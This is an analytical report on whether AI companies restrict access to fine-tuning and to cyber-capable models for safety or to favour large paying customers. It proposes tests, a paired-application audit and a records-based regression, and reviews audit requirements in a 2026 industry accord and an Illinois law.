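OpenAI ran its cyber programme and closed its fine-tuning platform in the same year, but it handled access differently in each case. For the cyber models, it named a danger, asked applicants who they were and what they wanted, and later required stronger proof. When it closed fine-tuning, it cited better models and falling demand, asked no new questions, and sorted organisations by whether they had recently used a tuned model. A security researcher without access to the cyber models could apply with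 evidence of being a legitimate defender, but OpenAI did not consider such evidence from a developer who first wanted to fine-tune a model in June 2026.

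## Tests that would tell safety gating from price discrimination

Customers who spend more tend to get fine-tuning access sooner. This pattern does little by itself to distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict it. Large firms are easier to identify and sue, they are worth more as buyers, and their projects are more likely to justify using scarce chips and staff time. Even so, critics often treat the pattern as their main evidence.

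The fact that big spenders get access more often may be only weak evidence of price discrimination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three explanations start out equally likely and that the probability of this pattern is 0.9 under price discrimination, 0.8 under cost rationing and 0.7 under safety gating. Observing the pattern would then raise the probability of price discrimination only from 33% to 37.5%.

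A good test looks for facts that are more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose a company rejects a rich applicant with a poor safety case, whatever it offers to pay, and admits a small vetted firm for little more than the cost of vetting it. If the probability of this is 0.5 under safety gating, 0.1 under cost rationing and 0.05 under price discrimination, and the three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of safety gating rises from 33% to 77%.

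### Seven tests

| What to observe | Safety gating | Price discrimination | Cost rationing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price: a rich applicant with a poor safety case and a small vetted one | The rich one stays out, and the small one pays about the cost of vetting | The rich one gets in at a high price, and the small one usually gets a cheaper version | Either gets in by covering its costs |
| Danger: a new model with more dangerous skills | The gate tightens | The gate follows demand | The gate follows running costs |
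| Monitoring of the largest accounts | The same or closer | Lighter, as a benefit of the contract | Lighter where review is expensive |
| The same model from another seller | An equally strict gate | Whatever suits that seller's market | A looser gate if the seller has spare capacity |
| Who decides | Safety staff with no sales bonus | Account staff with a sales bonus | Product and capacity managers |
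| Reasons for refusal | Identity, purpose or missing safeguards | Few refusals, but many quotes that customers decline | No capacity, or an unready project |
| Where the rule first appears | In a safety policy before launch | In a price list or sales plan | In quota notices, as supply changes |

The price test needs both the rich applicant and the small one, because either result alone can mislead. A vendor may refuse a rich customer that wants to copy the model, or one that sanctions law forbids it to serve. Since 7 May 2026, for example, OpenAI has refused even rich newcomers to its fine-tuning platform because it is closing the service. A vendor may also admit a small firm cheaply because vendors like to advertise promising start-ups.

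The danger test is hard to interpret when a model gets better at everything, because dangerous skills, popularity and running costs then rise together. Any of the three could explain a stricter gate on the newest model. It would be better to compare a small, cheap model that has strong hacking skills with a large, popular one that is fairly harmless.

A May 2026 Microsoft announcement allows an imperfect test of whether access restrictions follow danger. Microsoft kept its approval requirement for training GPT-5. In the same post, it offered xAI's Grok 4.3 and warned that the model carried "higher safety and jailbreak risk" than some other models on sale (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its refusals). Microsoft mentioned no approval process for Grok and told customers to read the model's documentation and run their own tests. This is slight evidence that the approval requirement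 doesn't follow danger. But the requirement covers training GPT-5, while the warning covers ordinary use of Grok, and a weaker model that refuses less may still be safer than a stronger one that refuses more.

The monitoring test requires outsiders to know what share of each tier's traffic the vendor scans, stores and shows to human reviewers, and how quickly it acts on abuse. Researchers should count automated and human review separately. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix abuse before suspending them, unless it is severe or keeps happening. If start-ups typically got two days to respond and large accounts got two months for the same kind of violation, big customers would in effect be buying leniency. The vendor might reply that cutting off a hospital harms patients, so researchers should compare customers whose suspension would do similar damage.

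A vendor may have no power over a partner's terms, so a mismatch between sales channels doesn't show that the company with the stricter gate was insincere. For example, Azure customers could avoid OpenAI's identity check for o4-mini, possibly because OpenAI didn't control Azure's terms. The test is better evidence of motive when one company sets the terms in every channel.

Outsiders can rarely observe a vendor's motives directly, so it matters who approves customers and how those people are paid. If an account manager earns commission on each customer they admit and nobody can overrule them, the vendor has given them a reason to ignore risk. The best evidence would be the approval log, the bonus formula and the number of times safety staff blocked a sale. A count of zero would be ambiguous, since sales staff may have learned not to put forward applicants who would fail.

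Sometimes the company does not make the final decision on who gets access. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Outside approval limits a company's ability to favour its best customers, but the company may still choose whom to put forward, and officials may favour certain customers too.

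Recorded reasons are useful only if they are specific. In May 2026 one applicant reported that Microsoft had refused its request for weaker guardrails, giving the reason as "Unmanaged". Outsiders can tell from this that the request was refused because of the applicant's account status, before anyone weighed its merits. Providers will usually be less frank, so a researcher should check a sample of recorded reasons against the original files, as the Financial Conduct Authority did with British banks.

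A precise rule written into a safety policy before launch is harder to dismiss as an excuse for price discrimination. A phrase as vague as "trusted customer relationships" could justify almost any customer list. Outsiders could check whether a developer kept a promise to require proof of ownership and a statement of purpose for every model above a stated level of biological skill.

### Which results would be informative

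The price and monitoring tests best distinguish safety gating from price discrimination, because a company can pass them only by giving up money, either by turning away a buyer or by continuing to monitor a customer who would pay for privacy. The decision-maker test is nearly as good, though outsiders can seldom run it. The channel test and the date of the rule are moderately useful, and the danger test is strong only when danger and popularity diverge.

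Safety gating, price discrimination and cost rationing could each lead a company to start with a few known customers, charge a high price, keep a waiting list or call its early customers "trusted", so these observations don't help tell them apart. Price discrimination and cost rationing are hard to distinguish unless the researcher knows what it costs to serve a customer. If two customers bring the same work and cost the same to serve, but the company quotes the richer one a higher price, cost can't explain the difference.

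### How the programmes score

In the next table, a "yes" is what we would expect if access were gated for safety. A dash means the question does not apply. The monitoring answers describe the published default rules, which private contracts may change.

| Programme | Refuses some rich applicants | Tracks danger | Equal monitoring | Same in every channel | Safety staff decide | Reasons recorded | Written first |
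|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini by usage tier | No | No | Yes | Unknown | No | — | Unknown |
| OpenAI, RFT of o4-mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 2026 closure | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, RFT of GPT-5 | Unknown | Partly | No | — | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, weaker guardrails | Unknown | Partly | No | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
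| Amazon, Nova Forge | Unknown | No | Yes | — | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, use of Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
| OpenAI, use of cyber models | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |

Adding up the answers would be misleading. OpenAI's closure of its platform gets three "yes" answers, but only because OpenAI refused rich newcomers along with everyone else, kept its ordinary checks in place and told developers why it was closing the service. It named no danger. Amazon gets a "no" for danger because it gave away the weights of Ergo, a strong coding model, while still charging for Nova Forge.

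The two programmes that most clearly restrict access according to danger govern the use of models with hacking skills, not fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuning gates, the identity check for o4-mini does best on these tests. There is no clear evidence that safety staff make the access decisions in any of the eight programmes, and for five of them there is no public information on this at all. Four test results are unknown for Microsoft's GPT-5 gate, the one most often open to the charge of favouring large accounts. Outsiders could fill some of these gaps by applying for access themselves, but filling the others would require the companies' files.

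### A paired-application audit

Where staff decide who gets access, a method from hiring studies could be used to test their decisions. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each given a typically white or typically Black name. Résumés with white names drew about 50% more calls from employers. Because the names were assigned at random, the rest of the résumé couldn't explain the gap. They also varied the quality of the résumés to see whether better credentials helped both groups equally.

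An audit of fine-tuning could vary budget in place of the name and stated safeguards in place of résumé quality. Researchers would recruit small firms with real, harmless projects and sort them into sets of four, matched by field, country, age, account history and readiness of their data. Chance would then decide which application each firm in a set sends:

| | Safeguards described | Safeguards not mentioned |
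|---|---|---|
| Budget of up to $500,000 a year | Firm A | Firm B |
| Budget of up to $20,000 a year | Firm C | Firm D |

All four firms would ask for the same model and the same amount of work, costing well under $20,000, so the vendor's costs would be about equal. A and C differ only in budget, as do B and D. A and B differ only in stated safeguards, as do C and D. The firms would apply in random order over several weeks, with requests worded similarly but differently enough that staff don't recognise a template.

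The applications should be truthful. Invented firms would fail an identity check or need forged documents, which rules out the method used in the hiring study. A research funder could instead guarantee the larger budget, so that firms A and B really have it. All four firms would adopt the same safeguards, such as an output filter, a named person responsible for the model and limits on which employees can use it, but only A and C would describe them at the start. Every firm would answer truthfully if the vendor asked.

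The main outcome would be whether the vendor grants access within 90 days. Researchers would also record how long a person takes to reply, the price, the monitoring terms and every question the vendor asks. They need the questions because a careful vendor may ask B and D about safeguards and then admit them. Researchers who counted only admissions would wrongly conclude that the vendor didn't care about safety.

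If the vendor restricts access for safety, a firm's safeguards, or its answers about them, should matter much more than its budget. If the vendor practises price discrimination, firms with large budgets should get higher quotes or a warmer reception for identical work. If it rations access because of cost, neither safeguards nor budget should matter much, although the vendor may favour richer firms in the hope of later business. To test for cost rationing, every refused firm would offer to pay for its own review and reserved hardware. If the vendor accepts, cost was probably the obstacle, although a vendor that practises price discrimination might also accept a generous offer.

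Researchers would need a large audit to detect a moderate effect of budget on access. Suppose that in 30% of pairs only the firm with the large budget gets access, in 10% only the firm with the small budget does, and in the rest both get the same answer. Researchers would need about 77 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. A small audit could still detect a rule that strongly favours large budgets. If six pairs got different answers and all six favoured the firm with the large budget, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided, in either direction, only about 3% of the time.

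The main confounder is that staff may treat a large budget as evidence of safety, assuming that a firm with $500,000 to spend has lawyers, insurance and a reputation to protect. All four firms should therefore provide the same proof of ownership, insurance and references. If budget still affects the decision, the vendor either wants the revenue or is relying on a stereotype about rich firms despite the documents.

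The economist James Heckman raised a subtler problem in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). Two groups of equal average quality can be admitted at different rates if their hidden qualities vary by different amounts. Suppose a vendor admits any firm whose overall quality clears a bar, and every firm's written application falls one point short of it. If hidden quality has a standard deviation of one point among small-budget firms and two points among large-budget firms, about 16% of the small-budget firms will clear the bar, compared with 31% of the large-budget firms. The vendor would seem to favour large budgets although it applied the same bar to both groups.

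Researchers can check whether hidden variation explains the gap by making some applications stronger overall. If the written applications were one point above the bar instead of below it, 84% of the small-budget firms would get access, compared with 69% of the large-budget firms. A gap that reverses suggests hidden variation, while one that persists suggests a real preference.

The ethical limits are tighter than in hiring audits. An employer loses a few minutes on a fake résumé, but reviewing an application might cost a vendor $3,000, or $462,000 for 154 applications. The firms that apply should therefore be genuine customers who would use the access, and researchers should spread them across several vendors and offer to pay for reviews. No application should propose a dangerous project to see whether it gets through. An ethics board should approve the design, researchers should tell vendors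 about the audit once it ends, and the results should not identify individual employees. Where places are scarce, each successful applicant may displace another customer, which is a reason to start with a small audit.

### A regression using company records

An audit can observe only the vendor's response to a few unusual applicants. Researchers would need the vendor's records to learn how spending affected real decisions.

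The debate about US mortgage lending shows why the records matter. Public data showed that lenders refused minority applicants more than twice as often as white ones, but left out facts such as credit history that might explain the gap. Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) collected the missing information from lenders for *Mortgage Lending in Boston*. They found that race still affected decisions after accounting for these facts, though much less than the raw gap suggested. Critics later disputed the quality of the data, so researchers studying fine-tuning should check records against the original files.

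A raw gap in admission rates between rich and poor customers could mislead. Suppose a vendor admits 90% of the firms it assesses as low-risk and 10% of those it assesses as high-risk, without looking at budgets. If it assesses a larger share of rich firms as low-risk, it will still admit rich firms at a higher rate.

| Applicants | Low-risk | High-risk | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 large spenders | 180 | 20 | 164 (82%) |
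| 800 small spenders | 400 | 400 | 400 (50%) |

Large spenders get in far more often, but only because more of them are low-risk. A regression could separate the two influences by estimating

log-odds of admission = a + b × log₁₀(spending) + c × risk + d × cost + e × readiness

where the odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of refusal. Spending is what the customer paid in the year before applying, cost is the expected cost of hosting and reviewing the project, and readiness scores the customer's data and way of measuring results. The regression should also allow for the model and the month, since chips may be scarcer at some times. If b came out at 0.69, a customer who spent ten times as much would have twice the odds of getting in, with everything else equal.

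If access is gated for safety, c should be strongly negative and b close to zero. Under price discrimination, b should be positive, but the effect may show up more in prices than in admissions, so researchers should run the same analysis on quoted prices. Under cost rationing, d and e should explain most of the variation in admissions. The most damaging result for a vendor that cites safety would be that higher spending helps applicants get access even when reviewers have marked them as high-risk.

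The regression needs an accurate risk score. If staff mark a small firm as high-risk because it is small, the score already contains the preference for large spenders, and b will be close to zero even though spending determines access. Researchers should have outside reviewers rescore a random sample of applications with budgets, account status and the original decision removed. A noisy score causes the opposite error if large spenders really are safer, because spending will pick up part of the effect of risk and b will be too large.

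The study should also account for customers who never apply. An account manager may discourage a weak candidate from applying, so the records should include enquiries. A customer without an account team may never reach the application form. If the study covers only completed applications, it can find that decisions were fair even when most small firms had no way to apply.

Researchers could compare how often large and small customers break the rules after being admitted. The comparison should cover only customers who barely qualified, since group averages also include customers who were never in doubt. If the vendor applies one safety standard, the two groups should break the rules at similar rates. A higher rate among the large customers would suggest that the vendor had applied a lower standard to them. Serious misuse is rare. If one customer in 10,000 is malicious, 5,000 admitted customers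 would include an average of 0.5 malicious customers. Researchers would therefore have to count more frequent events, such as training files that fail screening, and allow for lighter monitoring of some accounts.

The files would contain identity documents, unpublished research and customers' business plans. Researchers should therefore work on the vendor's premises, using files with names removed, and publish no results for groups so small that a customer could be identified. They should keep the details of the risk score private, because an attacker could use them to prepare an application. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove trade secrets from the report but should have no veto over its conclusions. The researchers should publish their plan before they see the data.

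### What outside audits could reveal

Few companies would volunteer for such a study, but some have agreed to outside audits of a different kind. On 29 September 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the auditors are to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

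An accord auditor could run the monitoring test by comparing how closely a company watches large and small accounts. But the accord's controls concern what models can do and whether they break into systems, and none of its four commitments requires the auditor to look at who gets fine-tuning or why. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public may learn little.

The timing is also poor. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs six days after the hiring deadline. Microsoft and Amazon, whose gates have the most unknowns, did not sign the agreement.

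Illinois will require more from 1 January 2028, when its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. The report must explain any material departure from the rules and assess whether senior staff have the power to carry them out. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

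This could help test who decides on access. If a framework stated that safety staff must approve every customer who fine-tunes a powerful model, an auditor could check whether sales staff had overruled them. The law seems to cover fine-tuning, since it counts making a model available for modification as deploying it. It also requires a report listing general restrictions on a new model's use, due at or before the model's release. That report would record when the rules were in place, which matters because companies might otherwise explain them only afterwards.

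The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore be taking a legal risk if it publicly described a sales tier as protection against bioweapons but described it in internal documents purely as a way to win contracts. To avoid that risk, a cautious company might call its customers "eligible" instead of "trusted" and give no safety reason for the tier.

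The audits will leave out much of the dispute. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a gate meant to stop fraud or harassment falls outside the definition. Companies can redact trade secrets, which will probably include prices and customer lists, though they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. If a company's framework doesn't mention customer tiers, its auditor may have no rule to check them against.

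The duties also fall on the company that trains a model, so they probably would not apply to Microsoft's gate on GPT-5, which OpenAI trained. Companies the law does cover may struggle to find good auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not yet exist.
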